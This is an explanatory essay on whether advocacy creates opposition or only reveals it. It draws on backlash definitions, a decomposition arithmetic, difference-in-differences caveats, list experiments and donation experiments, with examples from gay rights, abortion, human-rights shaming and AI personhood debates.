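# Did Advocacy Create the Opposition or Reveal It? Telling Backlash from Latent Opposition

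## What does it mean to say that advocacy created opposition, or only revealed it?

Campaigns for social change often meet opposition that few people had noticed before. A campaign creates opposition when it turns people against a cause they would otherwise have accepted or ignored, and reveals it when it gives people who already disliked the cause a reason to say so. Politicians, commentators and activists have argued about which of these happened over the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, school desegregation and same-sex marriage. The argument now extends to AI, because since 2022 American state legislators have introduced bills that deny AI systems legal personhood. If campaigning creates opponents, a movement may do better to wait or work quietly, but if it only reveals them, the same people would have held the same views without the campaign.

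In the mid-1970s a few American local governments passed laws that protected gay men and lesbians from discrimination at work. The county that includes Miami had one, and opponents campaigned to repeal it. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), a study of who drives opposition to gay rights in the United States, treats that campaign as the point when the American religious right took political shape. Its leaders then took the Miami organisation to cities across the country, where they fought similar ordinances.

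Two explanations fit these events. The ordinance may have turned residents who had given homosexuality little thought into opponents, because they saw the county take a side and resented it. Or the same residents may have long disapproved of homosexuality, and the ordinance was the first thing that gave them something to vote against. The petitions, sermons and repeal campaign would look the same in either case.

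Private opposition is the opposition people hold, whether or not they say so. Voiced opposition is the part of it that outsiders can see in speech, votes, donations, organisations or bills. Latent opposition is private opposition, or a settled readiness to oppose, that people have not yet voiced. It becomes revealed opposition when advocacy causes people to voice it. Created opposition is opposition held by people who would not have opposed the cause without the advocacy.

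The phrase "settled readiness" covers a Miami voter who had never heard of such an ordinance but whose religious convictions would have led him to reject one as soon as anybody explained it. His opposition was latent. His neighbour, equally unaware, might have gone either way depending on whether her pastor or her daughter explained it to her. If she ended up opposed, the ordinance and what followed created her opposition. In practice the line between these two cases is blurry, and many people may fall near it. Bishin and colleagues note that few Americans of the period had any exposure to gay people, who lived openly in large numbers only in a handful of cities, so activists had to cultivate hostility before they could use it.

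### What counts as backlash

Most public argument about such cases uses the word backlash, but writers mean several different things by it. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines it as "a large, negative, and enduring shift in opinion against a policy or group" in response to an event that threatens the status quo, such as a Supreme Court ruling. A drop of a point or two is too small to qualify, and a dip that fades within months is too brief. Above all, opinion has to shift, so people must come to hold a view they did not hold before.

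That last condition excludes much of what newspapers call backlash. In their 2020 paper, Bishin and colleagues specifically exclude counter-mobilisation, meaning organised action such as lawsuits, bills and recruitment drives by people who already oppose the cause. They also exclude cases where an event prompts people with strong existing views to speak out, which is revealed opposition. They grant that both may have serious consequences. For example, a movement can lose a referendum to voters whose opinions have not changed.

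Created opposition is also not always backlash. If a campaign turns twenty people in a large city against its cause, it has created opposition, but too little to call a backlash. The 2020 paper also requires that the reaction start with the public rather than with leaders. Suppose a campaign for a new right alarms a few prominent opponents, who then spend a year persuading neutral voters to reject it. Those voters would have stayed neutral without the campaign, so their opposition was created, but it isn't backlash in the strict sense because leaders started it. A finding of no backlash therefore doesn't rule out created opposition.

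Other scholars define backlash by what opponents do rather than by opinion. *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Zürn and Alter, 2020) requires a goal of returning to an earlier social condition, extraordinary aims and tactics, and entry into mainstream public discussion. *Backlash Against Rights* (Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez, 2026) also requires an extraordinary reaction, one that tries to undo an advance in rights by changing or subverting the rules and institutions behind it. It counts an appeal against a court decision through the usual channels as mere "pushback", but an attempt to strip the court of its authority as backlash. *Toward a Theory of Backlash* (Mansbridge and Shames, 2008) suggests limiting the term to acts of coercive power, which excludes honest persuasion.

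These definitions suit the study of conflicts over institutions, but they cannot settle whether advocacy created anyone's opposition. A group that has hated a policy for thirty years can produce a backlash by Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez's standard if it reacts in an extraordinary way, even if the policy gains no new opponents. The definition used by Bishin and colleagues is the only one of the four that requires a change of mind, so it is the most useful here. It is also the hardest to satisfy, and when Bishin and colleagues looked for such a shift over same-sex marriage, they found none.

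### Two worlds at the same date

Every claim that advocacy created opposition depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened at the same date without the advocacy. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1973 that the difference a cause makes "must be a difference from what would have happened without it", a line now quoted in statistics textbook chapters such as *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), in which political scientists explain backlash to general readers, warns that any claim of backlash involves guessing what would have happened without the event that set it off.

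Saying that advocacy created opposition means comparing opposition today with what it would be today without the advocacy. Comparing this year with last year answers a different question. Barclay and Flores illustrate the difference in *Backlash, Consensus, or Naturalization* with an imaginary policy whose public support is already rising when a legislature enacts it. If the law provokes a backlash, support starts to fall. If the law only reflects a change already under way, support keeps rising at the same rate, and if it lends the policy legitimacy, support rises faster.

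Their sketch also allows for advocacy creating opposition while support rises. Suppose support is at 30% and, without a campaign, would rise one point a year to 35% after five years. With a campaign, it reaches only 33%. Support has risen three points, but it is two points lower than it would have been. Opinion never fell, so backlash in Barclay and Flores's sense did not occur, but some people now oppose the policy who would otherwise have come to support it.

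### The arithmetic of created and revealed opposition

With the two worlds in place, the difference between creating and revealing becomes a matter of simple bookkeeping. Let P be the number of people who privately oppose a cause and e the share of them who voice it. Voiced opposition is then P × e. Write 1 for the world with advocacy and 0 for the world without it. The effect of advocacy on voiced opposition is P₁e₁ − P₀e₀, and adding and subtracting P₀e₁ splits that into two parts:

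(P₁ − P₀) × e₁ + P₀ × (e₁ − e₀)

The left part is created opposition, which is the number of additional opponents multiplied by the share of opponents who speak. The right part is revealed opposition, which is the number of people who would have opposed the cause anyway multiplied by the rise in the share who speak.

Take a town of 1,000 people. Without advocacy, 250 of them oppose the cause and 40% of those say so, which makes 100 voices. With advocacy, 400 oppose it and all of them say so, which makes 400 voices. The rise of 300 divides as follows:

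- Created: (400 − 250) × 1.0 = 150
- Revealed: 250 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 150

Half of the new noise comes from people whom the campaign turned into opponents, and half from people who had kept quiet.

Adding and subtracting P₁e₀ instead gives a different split, (P₁ − P₀) × e₀ + P₁ × (e₁ − e₀). For the same town, that makes 150 × 0.4 = 60 created and 400 × 0.6 = 240 revealed. The campaign now seems to have mostly revealed opposition, even though nothing about the town has changed.

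The two versions differ on 90 people, whom one counts as created opposition and the other as revealed opposition. Of the 150 converts, 60 would have spoken up even at the old rate of 40%. The other 90 speak up because the campaign both turned them against the cause and ended the reticence that would have kept them quiet. So the 300 consists of 60 voices that conversion alone would have added, 150 that frankness alone would have added, and 90 that needed both.

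Economists face the same problem when they study pay. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) sets out the standard method for dividing a wage gap between, say, men and women into a part due to differences in education and experience and a part due to differences in what the market pays for them. The same leftover term appears, and the result depends on which group's viewpoint the analyst adopts. Ronald Oaxaca, one of the method's originators, called this choice an "index number problem". Jann reports a proposal to average the two groups' rates. In the town, that would give a speaking rate of 70% and a split of 105 created to 195 revealed. This split looks fair but doesn't describe what happens in either world.

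Epidemiologists also have a name for the 90, which is mediated interaction. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argues that researchers should stop treating this component as a nuisance, since it often describes something real. One of its examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and in each group one adult turns female. The female comes from the males, but offspring require both her and a male, so they can't be attributed to either alone.

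In extreme cases, the choice of formula determines the entire split between created and revealed opposition. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins have any effect alone, but the patient recovers when they act together. In the equivalent town, there would be no opponents without advocacy, and any opponent would have stayed silent. Advocacy then produces 100 opponents, all vocal. The formula with e₁ gives 100 created and none revealed. The formula with e₀ gives none created and 100 revealed, although nobody in the town had any opposition to reveal before the advocacy.

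That absurd result is a good reason to prefer the version with e₁. The definition of created opposition also supports this version, because it depends only on whether a person would have opposed the cause without the advocacy, and none of the 150 converts in the original town would have. A practical reason is that the other formula requires the number of converts who would have spoken if they had become opponents and the climate had stayed as it was, and that situation exists in neither of the two worlds.

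The rejected formula answers a different question, which is how far vocal opposition would fall if only one of the two changes were undone. If an organiser could undo the conversions but not the new frankness, the 400 voices would fall to 250. If the organiser could instead restore the old reticence but undo no conversions, they would fall to 160. The second option would reduce opposition at a town meeting more, because converts who keep quiet add no voices there.

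### What the count of voices leaves open

Even once the weights are settled, the split is hard to find, because an observer can count voices but usually cannot observe P or e directly, and very different towns can produce the same count. In all four towns below, advocacy raises the number of voices from 100 to 400, and everyone who opposes the cause in the world with advocacy says so.

| Town | Opponents without advocacy | Share who say so | Opponents with advocacy | Created | Revealed |
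|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100% | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| B | 250 | 40% | 400 | 150 | 150 |
| C | 400 | 25% | 400 | 0 | 300 |
| D | 500 | 20% | 400 | −100 | 400 |

Town B is the case already described. The campaign created all of the new opponents in Town A and none of those in Town C. In Town D, the campaign worked in the sense that it persuaded 100 more people than it lost, but it also led to four times as much audible opposition. Local news coverage would be the same in all four towns.

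The figures for P are also net. The 150 extra opponents in Town B could be 150 people who turned against the cause, or 250 who turned against it while 100 others stopped opposing it. The campaign would look much more divisive in the second case, but a single survey taken in each world would not tell the two apart.

The formula also assumes that everyone who voices opposition feels it, but some people do not. A legislator with no opinion on a bill may vote for it because primary voters expect it, and a parishioner may sign a petition because everyone else in the pew has signed. If 50 of the 400 people voicing opposition in Town B are like this, private opposition with advocacy is 350, and the rise of 300 consists of 100 created, 150 revealed and 50 that are neither. Those 50 people can still swing a vote, but they may stop voicing opposition once the pressure ends.

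Organisations can have their own reasons to amplify opposition. Bishin and colleagues describe evangelical leaders discovering that opposition to gay rights raised money and mobilised followers. These incentives don't make the leaders insincere, but they mean that public opposition can grow even if the number of people who object does not. Claims about opposition can also be tactical. According to Good Authority, some opponents of school desegregation in the 1950s fought it by warning, often disingenuously, that moving too fast would inflame white resentment.

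Opposition that would have surfaced later without advocacy complicates the distinction in a different way. David Paternotte, of the Université libre de Bruxelles, makes a related objection to the backlash narrative itself. He accepts that the recent conservative offensive in Europe and elsewhere responds to earlier progressive gains, but argues that opponents also produce something of their own. Bishin and colleagues similarly describe activists who constantly look for openings, sometimes answering a gay-rights proposal and sometimes promoting restrictions nobody had provoked. If such people would have raised the issue anyway, advocacy changed when they spoke.

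How much that matters depends on when we compare the worlds with and without the campaign. Suppose that even without the campaign, an opponents' organisation would have arrived in Town B in the fourth year, and all 250 existing opponents would then have spoken up. In the first year, the campaign's effect is 300 added voices, half of them revealed and half created. In the fifth year, if opinion is otherwise unchanged, its effect is 150 added voices, all of them created, because the people it revealed would by then be speaking up in both worlds. The two formulas also agree by then, since no opponent in either world is keeping quiet.

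## Why does a rise in opposition after a campaign not show that the campaign caused it?

Suppose 100 residents of a town object to a cause before a campaign and 400 object a year later. This rise alone does not show that the campaign created 300 opponents, because opposition might have grown without the campaign. If the campaign did cause some of the rise, it may have created new opposition, revealed opposition that already existed, or both.

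Revealing opposition is also an effect, though people often treat "revealed" as the opposite of "caused". If 300 people disliked the cause all along and speak up only because a campaign provoked them, the campaign caused them to speak. So even conclusive evidence that a campaign made opposition louder may not show that it changed anyone's mind. Conversely, repeated interviews might show that 150 residents turned against the cause during the year, but because of a sermon or a crime unrelated to the campaign.

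*Backlash* (Ritter, Sun and Tyson, 2025), which reviews 91 articles, identifies the same two problems in research on governments that repress protest and then face more of it. It calls them "observability" (how do we know that protest after repression is a reaction to it?) and "attribution" (which mechanism produced the reaction?). In its model, whatever makes bystanders angry enough to join also encourages organisers to work harder, which brings in more bystanders. The size of the crowd therefore can't show whether anger or better organisation brought people out.

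### What else can make opposition rise

Opposition may already be growing when the supposed cause arrives. Many Americans blame the bitterness of the abortion conflict on *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling that made abortion a constitutional right. *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (Greenhouse and Siegel, 2011) shows that the conflict was escalating years earlier. Between 1967 and 1970, twelve states legalised abortion in limited circumstances, and four more allowed it without restriction early in pregnancy. The Catholic Church fought these reforms state by state, and they stalled after 1970, with attempts failing in twelve states in 1971 and 1972. New York's legislature voted to repeal its 1970 law, but the governor vetoed the repeal. In the 1972 presidential campaign, Republican strategists urged Richard Nixon to attack abortion to win over Catholic Democrats.

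Catholic leaders were reacting to the reform bills, though, so the reformers may have started the conflict even though the Court did not. This history also doesn't show that the ruling had no effect. Greenhouse and Siegel say they do not claim that the earlier conflict caused the later one. Professor Randy Beck, in a reply that the anti-abortion academic group UFFL describes on its blog, accepts that conflict came first but stresses the breadth of the ruling, which grew with each draft. A ruling can speed up a conflict already under way. To show that this one did, someone would have to estimate how fast the conflict would have grown without it.

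An outside change can also increase support for a campaign and opposition to it at the same time. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that, in representative surveys of American adults, moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023, along with the sense that AI is a threat and support for banning technologies related to AI sentience. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and new technology alone could have made some people more sympathetic and others more afraid, so these results don't show that advocates for AI alarmed the public.

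Mobile internet may be another shared cause. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2022), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, found that the spread of 3G networks in Europe cut the vote share of governing parties and raised that of populist anti-establishment parties. According to a World Economic Forum article (2019), uncensored mobile internet also increases protest. A region that gets a network might therefore see marches one year and a rise in populist voting the next, without either causing the other.

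Campaigners also tend to choose places where there is already trouble. An organisation that can afford to campaign in three cities may pick the three where a repeal petition is already circulating. Opposition there would probably have grown faster than elsewhere even without the campaign. The same difficulty arises with international criticism of governments. Courtenay Conrad and Jacqueline DeMeritt found that political rights deteriorate in countries that the United Nations shames for torture. But Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons point out in *Testing for Negative Spillovers* (2020) that the UN may shame countries where torture is already getting worse.

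Opponents can also act before a campaign starts because they see it coming. The UN Human Rights Council reviews every member state's record on a schedule it set in 2007, mostly by lottery, so a government due for review in 2011 had about four years' notice. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, allows for governments that change their behaviour in advance. Local opponents can also act early. If a council announces in September that it will debate an ordinance in January, a church can have its petition ready by Christmas, and a comparison that starts in January will treat those signatures as opposition unrelated to the ordinance.

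Sometimes the opposition stays the same and only the coverage changes. Suppose thirty residents have written to the council every month for years, and the local newspaper ignored them until a campaign made the subject newsworthy. A count of newspaper stories would show a surge, but the campaign would have neither created nor revealed the opposition, since the residents were already voicing it. Any count also depends on what it includes. *Measuring climate backlash in Twitter and Reddit archives* (2026) examined how strongly talk of climate action was associated with backlash language. Under a broad definition of backlash, the association was 13.5 percentage points weaker in its climate Twitter archive than in Reddit submissions. The differences between sources were much smaller when it counted only explicit backlash phrases.

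### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The usual way to deal with several of these problems at once is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that had a campaign with the change over the same period in places that did not. States that voted on Equal Rights Amendments, for example, can be set beside states that never did. Imagine two states in which researchers ask adults whether they oppose a cause, and take the answers as a measure of voiced opposition:

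| | Two years before the campaign | Start of the campaign | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign state | 17% | 20% | 35% |
| Comparison state | 18% | 18% | 28% |

Opposition rose by 15 points in the campaign state after the campaign began, but it also rose by 10 points in the comparison state, which had no campaign. Subtracting the comparison state's rise leaves an estimated campaign effect of 5 points.

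The subtraction depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the campaign, opposition in the campaign state would have risen by as many points as it did in the comparison state, reaching 30%. The two states can start at different levels. A scandal that adds six points in both states cancels out in the subtraction, but if it adds more in the campaign state, the extra points remain in the estimate of the campaign's effect.

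The estimate also assumes that, without the campaign, opposition would have risen by the same number of percentage points in both states. If opposition instead tends to grow in proportion to its starting level, the comparison state's rise from 18% to 28% corresponds to a rise from 20% to about 31% in the campaign state, and the estimated effect falls to just under 4 points. We can't tell from the table which assumption is right.

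Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call the assumption "fundamentally untestable", because nobody can observe how opposition in the campaign state would have changed without the campaign. Researchers can look at earlier years, though. In the two years before the campaign, opposition rose by 3 points in the campaign state and not at all in the comparison state, which casts doubt on the assumption. If that 3-point difference had continued, opposition in the campaign state would have risen 13 points without the campaign, and the estimated effect would shrink from 5 points to 2.

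Estimates from real data can disappear in the same way. Wang and colleagues re-examine a study of American states that raised their minimum wage in 2007, comparing 584 counties in those states with 1,377 counties in states that had not. After adjustment for observed differences between the counties, the increase seems to have cut teenage employment by 3.66%. But teenage employment in the same counties had already fallen behind by 3.8% the year before the increase. If that gap had recurred in 2007, it would account for the whole effect.

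However, the 3 early points in the campaign state could also have come from opponents who heard about the campaign and started organising before it began. Analysts usually rule this out with a "no anticipation" assumption. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, note that, taken literally, the assumption means only that the future cannot affect the past, which nobody disputes. Researchers usually mean that people did not change their behaviour once they knew about the plan. If they did, the proper starting point is the 17% from before the plan became public. From there, opposition rose by 18 points in the campaign state and 10 in the comparison state, so the effect is 8 points.

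So the same early rise can lower the estimate to 2 or raise it to 8, depending on why it happened. Dates and documents might reveal the reason, which more arithmetic won't, for instance if the opponents' minutes show them discussing the campaign months before its launch.

Small surveys make differences in earlier trends harder to detect. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a test of earlier trends can easily miss a real difference when the data are imprecise, and even exactly parallel earlier trends do not guarantee parallel later ones. If each figure in the table came from a simple random sample of 600 people, the margin of error would be about 6 points on the 3-point early gap and about 7 points on the 5-point estimate. A researcher could truthfully report no statistically significant difference in earlier trends even if a real difference were large enough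 to account for most of the estimated effect.

Wang and colleagues would rather know why trends diverge than assume that an old gap will continue. An overlooked difference between places biases the estimate only if it affects both where the policy or campaign happens and how fast the outcome changes there. Counties with higher minimum wages were more populous, whiter, better educated and less poor. Yet adjusting for such characteristics moved the estimate by less than one percentage point, partly because they explained only about 1.4% of the variation in employment trends among the comparison counties. By the same reasoning, campaigners bias the comparison a lot if they choose states because opposition is growing there, but little if they prefer states with big cities, unless opposition is growing at a different rate in those states.

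### When the news crosses the border

A comparison state is useful only if the campaign doesn't affect opinion there, but campaigns often make national news. Suppose opposition would have risen 6 points in both states without the campaign. The campaign adds 9 points in its own state, and news coverage of it adds 4 in the comparison state. Opposition then rises 15 points in the campaign state and 10 in the comparison state, so the standard calculation puts the campaign's effect at 5 points instead of 9. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) sets out the general rule that the method subtracts any spillover onto the comparison group from the estimated effect.

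The error can go in either direction. If viewers in the comparison state found the campaign persuasive and the coverage lowered opposition there by 3 points, opposition would otherwise have risen by 13 points there, and the true effect in the campaign state was only 2 points. A campaign that reaches the whole country through television or social media, and moves opinion equally everywhere, would appear to have no effect. The method therefore works much better for a city ordinance than for a national movement.

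Even an estimate without any of these problems would measure only voiced opposition. The 5 points could be new opponents, existing opponents who have started to say so, or both, and comparing the two states doesn't show which.

### Does promoting human rights make abuses worse?

Some critics of human-rights campaigns make a more elaborate claim than simple backlash, suggesting that governments under pressure reduce the abuses that outsiders watch and make up for it with others that are harder to trace. A government might, for example, allow more political meetings while more of its opponents disappear. Strezhnev and colleagues call this counteraction. The evidence for it is usually two correlations, in which a treaty or a shaming campaign coincides with better conduct on one right and worse conduct on another.

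Counteraction requires the improvement in one right to cause the decline in the other. Separate correlations between a treaty and each change don't test that link, even setting aside the likelihood that critics target governments that are already getting worse. If ten countries sign a treaty, five may allow more political meetings while the other five see more disappearances, without any government trading one for the other. The treaty might also have increased disappearances in some other way, such as by provoking nationalist anger at foreign interference, and would have done so even if nobody had been allowed an extra meeting.

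Strezhnev and colleagues test this with a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a result under a range of assumptions about something unknown. Here the unknown is the treaty's direct effect on the second right, meaning any effect that does not pass through the first. They assume a size for this effect, subtract it, estimate how much of the remainder could have come through the first right, and repeat with other sizes.

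The main example is Yonatan Lupu's 2013 study of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In a re-run of the study, countries that ratified the covenant scored about 0.06 higher on freedom of association and about 0.05 lower on disappearances, on scales from 0 to 2 where higher is better. If the treaty had no direct effect on disappearances, the whole 0.05 decline came through freedom of association. If the treaty directly lowered the disappearances score by 0.05, counteraction explains none of the decline. If the treaty on its own would have raised the score by 0.05, counteraction has to account for a fall of 0.10. This last case is the most favourable to the theory, because a government must then have been cancelling out a benefit.

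If the treaty was assumed to have no direct effect on the disappearances score, the estimate pointed towards counteraction but was too imprecise to count as evidence (p = 0.177). It became statistically significant only if the treaty was assumed to directly improve the score by about 0.1 standard deviations. That is larger than the treaty's effect on freedom of association, and it fits badly with Lupu's theory, in which courts do little about disappearances because evidence of them is hard to obtain. Lupu had offered counteraction only as a tentative explanation.

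Strezhnev and colleagues did not get as far as a sensitivity analysis with the other study they re-examined. In that 2008 study, Emilie Hafner-Burton argued that governments respond to public shaming by improving political rights and using some violence to offset the improvement. Strezhnev and colleagues filled in missing data, included only years with figures for both political rights and abuses, and measured shaming by the number of Amnesty International press releases and reports on each country. They found no significant improvement in political rights for violence to offset. The increase in killings, torture, imprisonment and disappearances was significant only when they controlled for one previous year of abuse rather than three. They suspect that Amnesty responds to trends lasting several years, in which case controlling for a single year would make its reports look like a cause of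 the abuses that prompted them.

These results weaken the evidence for counteraction but don't show that it never happens. The method gives up some statistical power, so it could miss a modest effect, and the treaty's influence on freedom of association was not especially strong. Researchers have long warned against crediting treaties with the good behaviour of states that were going to improve anyway. The same caution should apply to any claim of backlash, because a state that behaves badly after being criticised might have done so anyway.

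Schmidt had a better way around the problem of who gets criticised, because the UN's review schedule had little to do with governments' conduct. A lottery set part of the schedule, and for 56 countries the year of review depended on when their term on the Human Rights Council ended, which also took no account of their record. Schmidt compared countries under review with countries not under review between 2008 and 2020 and found no sign that reviews worsened torture, political killings or respect for human rights in general. This is good evidence against one kind of harm, but these were formal reviews by other governments, and a hostile publicity campaign might have different effects.

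Reviews made governments more likely to grant amnesties to political opponents and to put officials on trial for past abuses, and less likely to set up truth commissions. Schmidt thinks governments avoid truth commissions around a review because an inquiry could unearth new evidence against them. That may be right, but a government that has just begun prosecuting its officials might also see less need for a commission. The lottery gives good reason to believe the reviews caused the drop, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

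## Can hidden opposition be measured before a campaign brings it out?

To estimate how many of the people who speak out in opposition after a campaign are new opponents, a researcher needs to know how many already objected in private. This is easier to find out by asking people before the campaign starts. Once it is under way, some people have changed their minds and others have become more willing to voice objections they already had.

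### Why people hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he uses the idea to explain attitudes to communism in Eastern Europe, caste in India and affirmative action in the United States.

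Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates Kuran's theory with a scale from 0 to 100. A man's own preference is 30, and he gets some satisfaction from saying so. His neighbours would think best of him if he said 70. If he doubts that his answer will affect the outcome, and doesn't much mind being insincere, he says 70. If he cares about the outcome, his sincerity and his neighbours' opinion, he says something in between.

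Whether a person's neighbours approve of what he says depends on what everyone else is saying, so each person has a threshold, a level of public opinion at which he switches sides. Suppose ten people in a town all privately oppose a cause. The first will say so whatever anyone else does. The second and third will each speak once two others have spoken, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first person speaks, so he seems to be the only opponent. Then a campaigner makes a rude remark, and the second person decides that one other voice is enough. He speaks, which brings in the third person, who brings in the fourth, and so on until all ten are objecting, though nobody's opinion of the cause has changed.

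A perfect survey of private views would have found ten opponents both before and after the remark, but it would not have predicted the outburst, which depended on one person's threshold. Kuran (1989) points out that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1979, and that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was surprised.

Rasmusen notes that people also copy each other because they trust each other's judgement, as when a group in a Korean restaurant lets one person choose the dishes. The third man in the town may hear two neighbours object and conclude that they know something he doesn't. In that case they have created his opposition by persuading him. An outside observer could not distinguish this from people losing their fear one after another.

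Hidden opposition can also fade. According to the book's synopsis at Powell's, the bookseller, arrangements that survive because people hide their dislike of them may eventually win genuine acceptance. A measurement taken ten years before a campaign may therefore overstate how much hidden opposition remained when the campaign began.

### The list experiment

Pollsters can let people report an embarrassing view without admitting to it by using a method now usually called the list experiment. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023), which uses the method to study whether people intend to leave their partners, traces it to work by Miller in 1984.

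A researcher splits a sample into two groups at random. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I rent my home" and "I have been to a council meeting", and each person reports only how many are true. The average is 2.10. The second group reads the same four statements and a fifth, "I would object to a gay couple moving in next door", and its average is 2.45. Because the groups were assigned at random, the four harmless statements should contribute about 2.10 to the second average as well. The remaining 0.35 comes from the fifth statement, which adds 1 to the count of each person who agrees with it, so about 35% of people agree. If only 20% say so when an interviewer asks them directly, about 15 percentage points of opposition are hidden.

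Besides a random split, the calculation requires that the fifth statement not change how people count the other four, as it might if it startled them into rushing, and that people count honestly. A respondent for whom all five statements are true may say 4, because an answer of 5 would reveal that he agrees with the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to be all true or all false for the same person.

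Researchers can check some of this by also asking everyone the direct question whenever feasible, as *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) recommends. Among people who openly admit the view, the average item counts with and without the sensitive item on the list should differ by exactly 1, so a difference of 0.7 means something has gone wrong. But this check covers only people who don't hide the view. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) says that honesty on the sensitive item cannot be tested statistically because nobody knows the true answers. That is right for the people who matter most, those who deny the view when asked.

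*Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) finds that most of the published applications it checked violate the method's assumptions. The paper's suggested explanations include misreporting, groups that were not really random, and a sensitive statement that affects the other answers.

*When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) warns of a different problem, which arises when people disagree about which answer is embarrassing. People in a university district may hide their objection to gay neighbours, while people in a conservative congregation may profess an objection they don't feel. If the two groups are the same size and 15% of each misreport in opposite directions, the direct question and the list will give the same total for the town, and the researcher will conclude that nobody is hiding anything.

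This privacy requires a very large sample, because the harmless statements add variation unrelated to the view being measured. If each statement is true for about half of the respondents, independently of the others, two groups of 500 give a margin of error of about 13 points on the 35%, compared with about 3 points for a direct question put to all 1,000 people. With a 13-point margin, the 15 hidden points could be anything from 2 to 28. Getting the list's margin down to 3 points would take about 19,000 people. Asking everyone the direct question as well means the list only has to detect the view among people who deny it, but in this example that narrows the margin only from 13 points to 12.

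Measuring a change in hidden opposition is even harder. With 1,000 people surveyed before a campaign and another 1,000 after it, the margin of error on the difference is more than 18 points, so a campaign that turned one resident in ten against its cause would probably go unnoticed.

### Donating in private and in public

Another approach is to watch what people do when they think nobody will find out. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) did this with opposition to immigration in *From Extreme to Mainstream*. They had reason to expect hidden views, because Janus (2010) had found that American college graduates understate their support for immigration restrictions when an interviewer asks them directly.

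In 2018, researchers recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh metropolitan area. Donald Trump had won that area in the 2016 presidential election, but Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. The researchers told half the participants only the first fact and the other half only the second, so the two groups formed different impressions of their neighbours' politics from true information. Each participant could then authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which campaigns to reduce legal and illegal immigration. The donation cost participants nothing, and anyone who authorised it received an extra dollar. Half of each group read that their choices would stay anonymous, while the other half read that their decisions would appear on a website open to other participants from the area, in wording that suggested their names might appear too.

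| What participants learned | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

Among people who had heard about Clinton's victory, about a third fewer donated when the choice was public than when it was private. Among those who had heard about Trump's, there was no such gap. Private donation rates were almost the same in both groups, so nearly all of the 13-point rise in public donations was revealed opposition.

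The result for private views is less precise than it looks in the table, because the data are consistent with a shift of up to about 6 points in either direction. The 30% may also include people who simply wanted the dollar, so it isn't an exact measure of opposition to immigration. That affects the level but not the comparison, because all four conditions offered the dollar.

The experiment alone can't show whether news of Trump's win removed a stigma or news of Clinton's win imposed one. Bursztyn and colleagues favour the first explanation because of a smaller experiment they ran around the 2016 election. Before the vote, participants who had heard nothing about Trump's popularity donated less often in public than in private, and after his victory that gap closed. In the larger experiment, they also asked participants what share of Pittsburgh voters held anti-immigrant views. The average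 guess was 42.6% among those told of Clinton's win and 50.1% among those told of Trump's. But participants guessed after deciding whether to donate, so some donors may have raised their guesses to justify themselves.

People's guesses about what others think can be badly wrong. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 1975 study by O'Gorman, which found that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Opponents of desegregation who thought they were in a large majority had little reason to hide their views.

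In a second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,800 Democrats to split two dollars between themselves and a donor from the first study. They gave significantly more to people who had donated publicly in an area Trump had won than to other donors. The researchers' explanation is that the Democrats suspected these donors of going along with local opinion. If so, the inference was sensible, because public opposition is weaker evidence of private opposition in places where opposing is popular.

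In this research the signal was an election result, but advocacy also signals what other people think. A campaign that attracts visible support may make opponents more reluctant to speak. When a campaign loses a referendum by a wide margin, opponents learn that most voters agree with them. The town will then sound more hostile, even if the campaign persuaded several hundred people. Bursztyn and colleagues detected no change in private views, but they suggest that one could eventually follow. As more people voice a view, others hear it more often, and some may adopt it.

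### Opposition in the archives

Sometimes the opposition that seems to appear after a campaign was open all along, and observers forgot it. White resistance to civil rights in the American North is an example. According to one influential account, northern whites were broadly sympathetic until the movement turned radical in the late 1960s. Thompson's *Rethinking White Flight in Detroit* summarises writers who argue that Black militants and their white allies destroyed a liberal coalition that urban whites had supported.

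In *Obama, race and northern whites*, Kahlenberg points to a 1968 dispute in Brooklyn. A community-run school board dismissed eighteen white educators, and the teachers' union went on strike for 36 days. Its leader, Albert Shanker, had marched with Martin Luther King in Selma, and the union had sent teachers to the civil rights movement's Freedom Schools in the South. It would be strange to call such people latent opponents of civil rights, but their quarrel in 1968 was over who controlled the schools and who could fire teachers, issues that the Selma march had not raised.

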